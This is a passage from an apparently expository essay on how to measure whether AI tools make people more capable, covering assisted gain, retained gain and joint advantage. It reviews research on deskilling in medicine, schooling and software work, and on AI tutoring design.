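| With the tool or without it | They will be better | They do better with the program, and no worse when it is switched off |
| By what mechanism | AI supports their thinking | The program marks suspicious entries, and trainees spend the time this saves on the entries it did not mark |
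| Compared with what | Than before | Trainees hired in the same month who use the firm's printed checklist |
| By how much | Significantly | At least 10 more returns right out of 100 with the program, and at most 3 fewer without it |
| After how long | Over time | After six months of daily use |
| What counts as failure | We will learn from any result | If trainees miss either figure, the firm stops using the program, even if they like it |

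### Filling in the items

The partner has to say which trainees will improve, because the average result may not describe any of them. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study that compared the accuracy of people forecasting real events with an AI model to that of a prediction market, where people bet real money on the outcome. Most participants either accepted the model's answer and matched its accuracy, or used it to support a guess they had already made and did worse than the model alone. A minority combined the model's reasoning with their own and matched or beat the market. These results are preliminary, but a firm that looked only at the average would not know which of these groups its trainees belonged to.

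It also matters whether people already have the skill. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes people using a skill they have from people still acquiring one. The same person can do both, as when an experienced programmer starts using an unfamiliar library. Fan points out that large records of AI use come mostly from skilled work and show what people produced, while experiments on learning mostly involve students and test what they can do afterwards. We can therefore infer little about trainees from evidence that experienced advisers work faster with AI.

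The test must use tasks on which only a more skilled person would score higher. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which medical students made simulated diagnoses with AI advice. Some of them also learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Once the AI was removed, these students got 56% of 30 difficult cases right, against 48% for students who had received only the advice. But the correct answer to all 30 was "positive", so students who had become more willing to answer "positive" would also have scored higher. On the other 40 cases they did slightly worse, with 74% against 78%. The tax firm would have the same problem if every return in its test contained an error, so the usable version includes some returns without errors.

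Proposers often don't say whether people will have the tool during the test, and then treat results with the tool as if they showed how people perform without it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. For people who had asked for help, forecasts based on their scores during that period overestimated how well they did afterwards.

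A mechanism has to include what the user does because, as Fan notes, a student can use even a hints-only program passively. In the tax firm, if the mechanism is right, trainees will spend longer on the entries the program did not mark. If their scores go up but they spend no longer on those entries, the program has helped in a different way from the one the partner described, and she can't assume it will help with errors it doesn't recognise.

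The choice of comparison can change the size of a result several-fold. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also reanalysed Corbett and Tangen's experiment on 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology. Some had a personalised conversation with an AI system that tried to correct it. Immediately afterwards, they believed the misconception less than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral, by 37 points on a 100-point scale. The difference was only 10 points when they were compared with people who had read a textbook-style passage on the subject. Both figures are correct, but the 10-point difference is the relevant one for a school that already has textbooks.

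Two months later, the difference had shrunk from 37 points to 21. Only about 6 points of that drop came from the benefit wearing off as people returned to their old belief. The other 10 came from the comparison group, whose belief had weakened without any correction. This is one reason to keep testing the comparison group for as long as the users.

A test can also come too early. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of earlier experiments on AI advice, found that most of them gave people little chance to learn to tell when the advice was reliable. It also found tentative evidence that people and AI did better together in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. So the partner may be right to ask for six months instead of an afternoon. If she sets the date in advance, she can't ask for another six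 months after a poor result.

The partner should state the smallest gain that would justify the cost of the program. "Significantly" isn't enough, even in its statistical sense, because a trial with enough people can detect a difference too small to matter. If she also promises that trainees will do no worse without the AI, she has to state the largest loss she would accept, since no trial can show that a loss is exactly zero. Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school classes an AI mathematics tutor, and those classes later scored 0.4 points out of 100 lower than ordinary classes on an exam without it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues calculated that the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 4.2 points lower to 3.3 points higher. They declined to conclude that the pupils' ability was unharmed, because nobody had justified a limit on the acceptable loss for that exam. A school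 that could accept a loss of 5 points can be fairly confident that the tutor is safe in this respect, but a school that could accept only 3 can't.

It helps to write down what would count as failure before there are results to defend. Fan does this for a proposed study of students who use AI in their courses. The results would be evidence of harm if students who left the writing and checking to AI later did worse when working without it, if those who left more to AI did worse still, and if the pattern held at several sites and in an experiment. They would be evidence of benefit if students who kept the thinking for themselves did at least as well without AI and also saved time.

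### Three quantities

Three subtractions cover most of what people mean when they say that AI makes someone more capable:

- **Assisted gain** = score of people using the AI − score of comparable people without it
- **Retained gain** = score of former users without the AI − score of comparable people who never had it
- **Joint advantage** = score of person and AI together − score of whichever does better alone

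The assisted gain measures how much better people perform while using the technology (an effect "with" it), and the retained gain measures how much better they perform without it afterwards (an effect "of" it). Suppose the tax firm tests everyone in its trial on 100 returns after six months, then tests a newer model when the supplier releases one.

| | First model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees without AI | 55 | 55 |
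| Trainees using AI | 75 | 88 |
| AI alone | 70 | 90 |
| Former users without AI | 48 | not yet tested |
| Assisted gain | 75 − 55 = **+20** | 88 − 55 = **+33** |
| Retained gain | 48 − 55 = **−7** | unknown |
| Joint advantage | 75 − 70 = **+5** | 88 − 90 = **−2** |

With the first model, the program easily passes the partner's test for performance with the tool but fails her test for performance without it, because she had allowed a loss of at most 3.

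When the firm switches the program off, its users' scores fall by 27 points, from 75 to 48. Twenty of those points came from the program's help, and a trainee would lose them even if she had kept all her skill. Only the other 7 are a difference in what the trainees themselves can do.

The −7 also does not mean that anyone got worse. Suppose all the trainees scored 45 when hired. After six months, those who used the program have improved by 3 points and those who used the checklist by 10. If the firm had tested only the program's users, before and after, it would have reported a small success.

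A single figure for the retained gain can also mislead. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which medical students trained with an AI that was wrong about one type of case. Later, without the AI, they got 26% of those cases wrong, compared with 1% for students who had trained without it. On other cases, they made slightly fewer mistakes than the comparison group. If the test had contained few cases of the type the AI got wrong, the students would have seemed unharmed.

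With the newer model, the assisted gain rises to 33 points because the program has improved, and the supplier will probably advertise that figure. But the firm could have gained 35 points by letting the program check the returns alone. The trainees now lower the program's score by 2 points instead of raising it as before, because they overrule the program when it is right more often than they correct it when it is wrong.

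These two quantities have opposite signs in published research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) called a positive assisted gain "human augmentation" and a positive joint advantage "human-AI synergy". Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone. In those, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Nobody can calculate the joint advantage for the other 1,784, which is a good reason to test the AI alone even when nobody plans to use it that way.

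The joint advantage assumes that the person or the AI could attempt the task alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) objects that comparisons with a single person or system exclude tasks that neither could attempt alone. It also cites Riedl and Weidmann's finding that people's ability to solve problems alone is distinct from their ability to solve them with AI. The tax firm therefore shouldn't assume that the trainee who scores highest without the program will also do best with it.

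### Which verdict matters, and when losing a skill is acceptable

If the firm only wants its returns checked correctly, it should look at the joint advantage. With the first model, it should keep trainees involved if 5 more correct returns out of 100 are worth their wages. With the newer one, it should let the program work alone unless the trainees do something the test doesn't measure, such as phoning a client about a missing receipt.

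The assisted gain matters when a person has to do the job anyway. If the law requires a human adviser to check every return, the firm can't use the program alone, so it needs to know whether advisers do better with the program than without it. For a college that trains tax advisers, the retained gain matters most, and a course that produces a retained gain of −7 has failed even if its students' coursework looks good.

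A negative retained gain isn't always a reason to reject a tool. Few people mind that they can no longer use logarithm tables. Losing a skill is acceptable if the tool will be there whenever someone needs it, if nobody needs the skill to check the tool's work, and if the skill isn't a step towards another one people still need. Cockpit automation doesn't meet the first condition, because pilots most need their flying skills when it has failed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites research showing that the skills pilots rarely practise in automated cockpits fade, especially mental ones such as navigating and remembering procedures.

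It also matters who else has the skill. In *The Age of De-Skilling* (extracts in Bownds, 2025), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that human capability lies in networks of people as well as in individuals. We have plenty of pencils even though no one person knows how to make one, because foresters, miners, chemists and others each do part of the work. By the same reasoning, one tax adviser can safely forget how to check a return by hand if a colleague remembers. The argument fails if every firm buys the same program and all their trainees lose the skill.

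The −7 is probably acceptable to the tax firm for a trainee who will move to another department next year, but it is not acceptable for one who will later approve returns that the program has already checked. Her job will be to find the program's errors, and even the newer model gets 10 returns in 100 wrong.

### The framework of Di Santi and Florida

Di Santi and Florida, whose simulation of people losing skill appeared in the previous section, built it to try out four measures. They wanted to distinguish amplification, in which people and AI do better together and the people keep their abilities, from delegation, in which the AI takes over the reasoning. Their measures give these results for the tax firm:

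| Measure | Formula | First model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Amplification Index | joint advantage ÷ better score alone | 5 ÷ 70 = +0.07 | −2 ÷ 90 = −0.02 |
| Dependency Ratio | AI alone ÷ person and AI together | 70 ÷ 75 = 0.93 | 90 ÷ 88 = 1.02 |
| Human Reliance Index | 1 − Dependency Ratio | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Human Cognitive Drift Rate | change in users' unassisted score ÷ time | (48 − 45) ÷ 6 = +0.5 points a month | unknown |

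The Amplification Index expresses the joint advantage as a proportion, which helps when comparing tests with different scales. Whenever the AI alone beats the person alone, as it does with both models here, the Amplification Index equals (1 / Dependency Ratio) − 1, so either can be calculated from the other. The Human Reliance Index also contains the same information.

The Dependency Ratio doesn't measure how much anyone depends on AI. Suppose an adviser and an AI program would each score 80 alone, and the adviser never opens the program. She scores 80, so her Dependency Ratio is 80 ÷ 80, or 1. Under Di Santi and Florida's guide to interpreting the ratio, her work would count as AI-dominated. To find out how much she relies on the program, her firm would have to look at how she uses it.

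The drift rate is the most useful addition because it requires regular tests without the AI during the period when people are using it, so a firm could catch a decline early. Di Santi and Florida also tested their simulated people on harder and less familiar tasks, where a loss of skill might show before it affected routine work. But the drift rate compares users only with their own earlier scores. The tax trainees have fallen 7 points behind their colleagues, but their drift rate is positive, which would count as amplification on this measure.

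The drift rate can also be close to zero after a large loss of skill if the tests come too late. Di Santi and Florida ran a set of simulations in which people used AI about four-fifths of the time, and varied how quickly unused skills faded. The skill that people kept ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the drift rate was almost exactly zero throughout. They calculated the rate near the end of each run, when skills had probably stopped falling.

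Di Santi and Florida tested the four measures only on simulated people and leave studies of real people to future work. They also give a hypothetical example of an engineer diagnosing faults, who scores 0.70 alone and 0.92 with an AI that scores 0.80. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues applied a measure much like the retained gain to four existing experiments with human participants. Neither group claims to know how much dependence on AI is acceptable.

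### Matuschak's objection to test scores

Andy Matuschak would probably object to the partner's choice of task. He points out that we don't judge Mathematica, a program for doing mathematics by computer, by how many students use it, whether it raises their test scores or how much faster they solve problems. He thinks those figures may be relevant, but that the number of powerful insights the program makes possible is closer to its real purpose. Similarly, he thinks that how much readers remember from a text with built-in quizzes may be relevant but doesn't capture the text's real purpose, because he wants to help people do what they find meaningful.

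Matuschak also doubts that a typical trial can teach much. In his 2021 essay on tools for thought, he complains that researchers run elaborate studies of interfaces so badly made that few people would choose to use them. *Tool-makers usually lack connection to a serious context of use* adds that academic tool-makers generally use artificial data and artificial standards of success. He prefers the example of Pixar, which develops its technology while making films that it intends to release. *Effective system design requires insights drawn from serious contexts of use* argues that when people don't use a system seriously, its designers learn little that they couldn't have worked out without building it.

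This is a good argument against convenient tests, but following it makes measurement much harder. A mathematician may have no powerful insight in six months, with or without a new program, and her colleagues may take years to agree on whether an idea was powerful. If each user has a different purpose, there is no common score to average. Matuschak admits he doesn't yet know how to measure the purpose he cares about.

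Matuschak's own standard still needs a comparison. He asks how many insights Mathematica enables "on the margin", meaning insights people would not have had without it. Answering that requires knowing what similar mathematicians achieve with other tools. He therefore gives a proposer good reason to choose a different task, but not to leave out the comparison.

A proposer can partly meet his objection by choosing a task that fits the purpose and then testing the connection between the two as a second claim. The tax firm's purpose is for its clients to pay the right amount of tax, and the score on 100 test returns is only a substitute for that. Two years later, the firm could check whether the tax authority had corrected fewer of the returns handled by trainees with high scores. If it had corrected just as many, the firm would need a better test before judging another program.

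## Handing work to AI

The partner at the tax firm expects the program to take over part of the trainees' checking and leave them more time for the rest. Every claim of this kind has three steps: an AI system does part of a task, the person gets back some time or attention, and they use it for something worthwhile.

Any of these steps can fail. The AI system may do its part so badly that the trainee has to redo it. She may save only two or three minutes at a time, too little to use for anything. Or she may save a whole afternoon and spend it putting more returns through the program, or go home early. Whether handing over work makes her more capable depends on the third step, so a proposal has to specify how she will spend the saved time.

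### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing limits how much time there is to redirect. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that a computer can divide among them. The same reasoning applies to a person who hands over part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original working time spent on the part that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

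Suppose an adviser spends ten hours on a report, six drafting it and four talking to the client and deciding what to recommend, so f is 0.6. If AI makes drafting ten times faster, s is 10, and the speed-up is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Drafting now takes 36 minutes, but the other work still takes four hours.

| Drafting with AI | Extra time for checking | Total hours | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
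| 10 times faster | none | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 times faster | none | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Instantaneous | none | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 times faster | 2 hours | 6.6 | 1.5 |

Replacing the first AI system with one that drafts ten times faster saves the adviser only another half an hour. The time she spends checking matters much more. If she needs two hours to check a draft she didn't write, her speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.5, and if she needs 5.4 hours, she saves no time. Once drafting is fast, she can save much more time only by also handing over some of the remaining work, and checking is an obvious candidate.

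### More code, but few more releases

Software is a good place to see what happens next, because programmers' tools record each stage of the work. A programmer writes code and saves a set of changes as a commit. She then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version. Later, the team publishes a release, which is a numbered version for users.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool in the study, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, increased their activity much more at some stages than at others.

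| Stage | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Amdahl's law could explain a gap like this. If writing code had taken up about 23% of the work, and AI made it instantaneous but changed nothing else, releases would rise by 30%. That share seems plausible for a job that also includes deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing other people's changes, though the study did not measure it.

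Demirer and colleagues fitted a more flexible model, in which extra AI output from one stage can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. Zero would mean that no replacement is possible. At 0.25, extra code does little to replace the people who review and release it, and even unlimited code would raise output by only a limited amount.

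They also looked at four app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any of the four. Perhaps many of the extra apps were poor, or users hadn't found them yet. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they were starting a busy project.

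### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the work inside one company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit its engineers' spending on AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

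Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared developers who adopted AI with their coworkers in the same months and estimated a gain from AI of about 1.5 times. Other reasonable methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was not statistically significant. Because the study did not randomly assign developers to use AI, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

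The gain also took time to build up. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and reached twice its earlier level only after about nine months. That fits Engelbart's expectation that most of the benefit comes from adjusting to a tool. The gain was much larger for newer code than for code from before 2022, where it was small and could have been due to chance. This difference may help explain why early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers on mature projects in a trial by the research organisation METR.

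Developers used most of the time they saved to produce more code. They also worked about one extra day a month, but that accounts for at most a fifth of the increase. The extra pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. They also had to be reviewed, and while the company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

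| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

So the company handed over much of the checking as well. Quality did not suddenly fall. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. But those measures miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, and He and colleagues say that none of their checks shows how much the added code was worth. Code review is also one way programmers learn from each other. When a reviewer approves a change without comment, the record doesn't show whether she understood it perfectly or barely looked at it.

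The company had chosen to count merged pull requests, so it could announce that it had reached its goal. To claim that its engineers had become more capable, it would also need to know whether customers got better software and what the engineers could still do without the tools.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

People who hand over a task get less practice at it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested whether this makes any difference after a single short session. The participants were 1,222 adults in the United States, recruited through a website that pays people to take part in research.

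In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask a chatbot for help. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could just type "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

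The second experiment repeated this with two improvements. Everyone first took a short test without AI, so that Liu and colleagues could use the same rule in both groups to exclude people who couldn't do fractions. People without the chatbot had a panel of worked examples, which disappeared at the point when the other group lost the chatbot. The third experiment used questions about short texts instead of fractions.

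| Experiment | People analysed | Correct on the final three questions: AI group, others | Skipped: AI group, others | Difference in correct answers, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% | −0.45 |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% | −0.20 |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% | −0.42 |

In all three experiments, the people who had used AI did worse once they no longer had it. They also skipped more questions, although in the second experiment this difference could easily have been due to chance.

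How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. The people who asked for answers got 65% of the final questions right, while those who asked for hints got 76%, almost the same as the 77% scored by people who never had access to it.

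These results don't show that asking for hints protects people, because people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. Those who had a chatbot and ignored it got 89% right, 12 points more than the group that never had one. The chatbot can hardly have helped them, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the short test at the start found no clear difference between the groups. The people who asked for hints may also have been unusually motivated. Testing whether hints are safer than answers would require assigning people at random to get one or the other. Even if hints are safer, these results give no sign that they taught people more than working alone did.

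### Whether the data support the headlines

*Wired* covered the experiments under the headline "Using AI for Just 10 Minutes Might Make You Lazy and Dumb". Health Nerd (2026), a writer on health research, answered "Probably not" in an October newsletter article, *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?*

One of its criticisms, that the first experiment is useless, is largely right. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems or failed a simple attention check. Weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers, so the exclusions removed only 3% of that group, compared with 26% of the other group. If everyone excluded had got all three final questions wrong, the scores would have been 55% for the AI group and 54% for the others. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the exclusions could account for the whole difference.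 Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which is why they ran the second experiment.

Skipped questions count as wrong, which explains part of the effect in the other two experiments, perhaps half in the reading experiment. Health Nerd also argues that skipping explains nearly all of the effect in both, but the published averages don't support this. In the reading experiment, the AI group's skip rate was 7 percentage points higher than the others', and its share of correct answers was 13 points lower. Of the questions they answered, the AI group got about 83% right and the others about 90%. In the second fractions experiment, the same calculation gives about 79% and 83%.

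Health Nerd suggests that the group without the chatbot may have secretly used one in another window. This probably wasn't common in the fractions experiments, because a modern chatbot gets such problems right and the group scored only 77%. Secret use is harder to rule out in the reading experiment, where the group scored 89%.

The most persuasive alternative explanation is that people put in less effort after losing a tool they have just been given. Participants were earning about three dollars and had no reason to care about the last three questions. Removing a panel of worked examples from the other group doesn't fully rule this out, because that is a smaller loss than a machine that supplies every answer. In both fractions experiments, one of the three final questions had also appeared earlier. People working alone had already had to solve it themselves, so part of their advantage may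 have come from practice on that exact problem.

The second experiment gives the most trustworthy estimate for fractions, a retained gain of about −6 points right after a session of roughly 15 minutes. The difference is real but small, and may come from lower effort, missed practice or both. Nobody tested the participants again the next day, so the experiments don't show that anyone became lazy or less intelligent. Liu and colleagues say they don't know how long the effect lasts.

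### Learning to program with AI

Most adults in Liu's experiments had learned fractions years earlier. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested people who were learning something new. They gave 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, two tasks using a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

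The programmers who had used AI got 50% on the quiz, and those who had written the code themselves got 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI system's work. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of them spent so long writing questions to the assistant that they saved no time at all. In that case, handing over the work failed at the second step as well as the third.

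Again, people used the assistant in different ways. Those who had it write all the code, or find all their mistakes, tended to score below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, tended to score 65% or more. As with the hints in Liu's experiment, these programmers chose how to use AI, and there were only a few in each group. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month with the library.

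### Doctors who had used AI for months

Experienced professionals already have skills they could lose. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without such a system after they had been working with one.

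The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations they did without AI. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

If the doctors had used AI for the patients most likely to have growths, the examinations without AI would have found fewer even if no doctor had lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues report that the date of the examination decided whether it was done with AI, which makes this kind of selection unlikely. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. The patients may have differed, the season did, and something else at the centres may have changed. No group of doctors worked without AI throughout, so we can't tell how much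 detection would have fallen anyway.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in a Norwegian trial through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
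|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a final rate anywhere from about 23% to about 31%, which leaves room for a loss almost as large as the Polish one. They also got no measurable help from the AI, and people may not lose a skill to a tool they hardly rely on.

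On average, the inexperienced doctors reached the last stage about a year and a half after the first, and doctors in training might be expected to improve over that time. If similar doctors without AI would have improved, the lack of improvement here would be a loss, as it was for the tax trainees in the previous section, but the trial had no such doctors for comparison. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. Together, the two studies justify testing doctors regularly without AI, but they don't establish that using it for a few months makes doctors worse.

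### Pupils who use AI for homework

Homework gives pupils practice, so if an AI system does it for them, they save time but lose that practice. Two large studies of school and college records suggest that many students now use AI this way, and that it sets them back a good deal.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records from ALEKS, an American online mathematics program, to compare the time students spent on word problems and graph problems. A student can copy a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a graph problem requires moving points and lines on the screen. Time on the two kinds followed similar trends before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Over the next eleven quarters, time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students.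 It did not detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

In unsupervised placement tests, the time students took on word problems fell relative to the time they took on graph problems, but in supervised tests it did not. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, it should have fallen in both.

Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at 6,698 answers to questions that the program had chosen at random in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. FutureEd, an education think tank, puts the share of correct answers at about 60% after the change, which implies that it had been about two-thirds. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. It is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the students that would make them worse at word problems under supervision and much better without it.

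Nobody observed the students using AI, which is the weak point in this evidence. The supervised result is also much less precise than the study-time figures, with a plausible range from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. And the study times and test answers came from different datasets, so they don't show that the students who hurried through their homework were the ones who later did badly.

The second study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), did follow individual pupils. It used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 and compared changes in their marks as they started using AI at different times. After they started, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on homework fell by 30%, from an average of 64 minutes per assignment to 45, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. But within six months, their marks in monthly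 exams without AI had fallen by 20%. Marks fell by 18% in the high-school entrance exam and by 24% in the college entrance exam, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

The pupils saved 19 minutes on each assignment, but whatever they did with that time did not make up for the loss in their exam subjects. TechBriefly's *Students who relied on AI performed worse on later exams* (2026) reports that about 80% of the loss was associated with pupils finishing homework unusually quickly. If that is right, having AI available did much less damage than using it to avoid the work. According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*, marks fell most in social sciences, by 27%, while marks in Chinese fell by 9%. Younger pupils lost more than older ones.

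A fall of 20% is very large, and pupils chose when to start using AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* points out that something else may have caused both the AI use and the lower marks. In parts of China, for example, many parents move away for work, and a child left behind might turn to AI and also do worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that pupils who don't use AI almost never suffer a 20% drop, so such events can't explain the whole fall. They could still explain some of it, which would make the loss caused by AI smaller than 20%.

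Even so, some loss is likely. Bastani and colleagues' randomised school trial also found that pupils with an unrestricted chatbot did better during practice but worse in the exam. This fits the evidence on calculators, which did little harm in lessons where children kept practising arithmetic by hand, because pupils who have a chatbot do their homework miss that practice.

There is some evidence that such losses can last for weeks. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a study in which students learning a game learned less if they could ask AI for help whenever they wanted. The difference remained when researchers tested them weeks later. Some of the students with AI help said they knew that asking too often would hurt their learning but asked anyway when they reached a difficult position, so a warning to use AI responsibly may not be enough. In all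 of these studies, people lost or failed to gain particular skills. Basic cognitive abilities such as working memory are probably much harder to damage.

### What to measure

To show that freed effort is being put to use, a proposer should measure the work it was meant to improve and compare it with the work of similar people who don't have the tool. The tax firm would record how long its trainees spend on the entries the program did not mark, and how many of the errors in those entries they find. Both figures should be higher than for the trainees with the printed checklist. If trainees spend longer on those entries but find no more errors, they have not used the saved time well. A software company could count the new features that customers still use after three months, and a school could ask pupils to explain a topic they had more time to read about.

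A retained gain that falls below zero in regular tests is the sign that people are losing skill. The tax firm could switch the program off for one morning a month and give both groups of trainees the same 20 returns, some without errors. Twenty returns are too few to judge one trainee, but the group averages over several months would show whether the gap between the groups was widening. The firm should also watch for trainees who approve returns faster than anyone could read them, because they may start doing this long before their test scores fall.

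## Being taught by AI

A chatbot that can do a pupil's homework could also set her exercises, let her try them and explain her mistakes. This would save her no time, and she might well spend more. If the teaching works, the benefit is a positive retained gain.

### How teaching raises unassisted performance

Suppose a thirteen-year-old boy is learning to solve equations such as 3x + 5 = 20. A good teacher starts by solving one for him and explaining each step. Beginners usually learn faster from a few worked examples like this than from attempting the same problems unaided, because they don't yet know the method and spend most of their effort guessing what to do. Once the boy understands the method, more examples help him little, and he needs to solve problems himself.

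Those problems should be slightly harder than the ones he finds easy. He should get some of them wrong, or he is only repeating what he already knows, but not all of them, because then he has little to build on. He also needs prompt feedback. If he subtracts 5 from only one side of the equation, someone should tell him before he makes the same mistake in ten more problems.

At first the teacher may suggest the student's next step. Later she asks him what he would do, and eventually she says nothing. Educators call this temporary help scaffolding. If she never withdraws it, he learns to solve equations with her help, but he'll have to solve them alone in the exam.

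Recalling something also fixes it in memory better than rereading it. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006) had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. The students who reread it recalled more of its ideas after five minutes (81% against 75%) but fewer after a week (42% against 56%). A teacher who tested them only at the end of the lesson would have concluded that rereading worked better.

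### Building this into an AI tutor

An AI system can supply all of these, but some need much more design than others.

| What helps people learn | How a designer can supply it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | The model writes out a full solution to a similar problem | The solution may be wrong |
| The right difficulty | Software records each answer and uses the record to choose the next problem | A plain chatbot waits for the learner to choose |
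| Retrieval from memory | The tutor asks before it explains, and brings old questions back days later | Learners don't come back |
| Prompt feedback | The designer gives the model the correct solution and a list of common mistakes | Without them, the model may mark a right answer wrong |
| Help that fades | Instructions tell the model to start with the smallest useful hint | Learners keep asking until the hints add up to the answer |

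Feedback and explanation are the parts of teaching that AI can provide most easily. It can respond to a mistake within seconds and explain a step in several ways at any hour, which a teacher with thirty pupils can't do. A chatbot can also write worked examples. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people practising mathematics, those who saw solutions written by ChatGPT gained 17%, compared with about 2% for those who had no help. Those who saw solutions written by human tutors gained slightly less than the ChatGPT group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

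Fading is the hardest, because developers train chatbots to be helpful, and the obvious way to help someone who asks for an answer is to give it. Instructing a chatbot to behave like a teacher may not be enough. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a physics tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers found that a written prompt could not reliably lead students through a problem with several parts, so they wrote software that presented the parts one at a time and gave the model a full solution to each.

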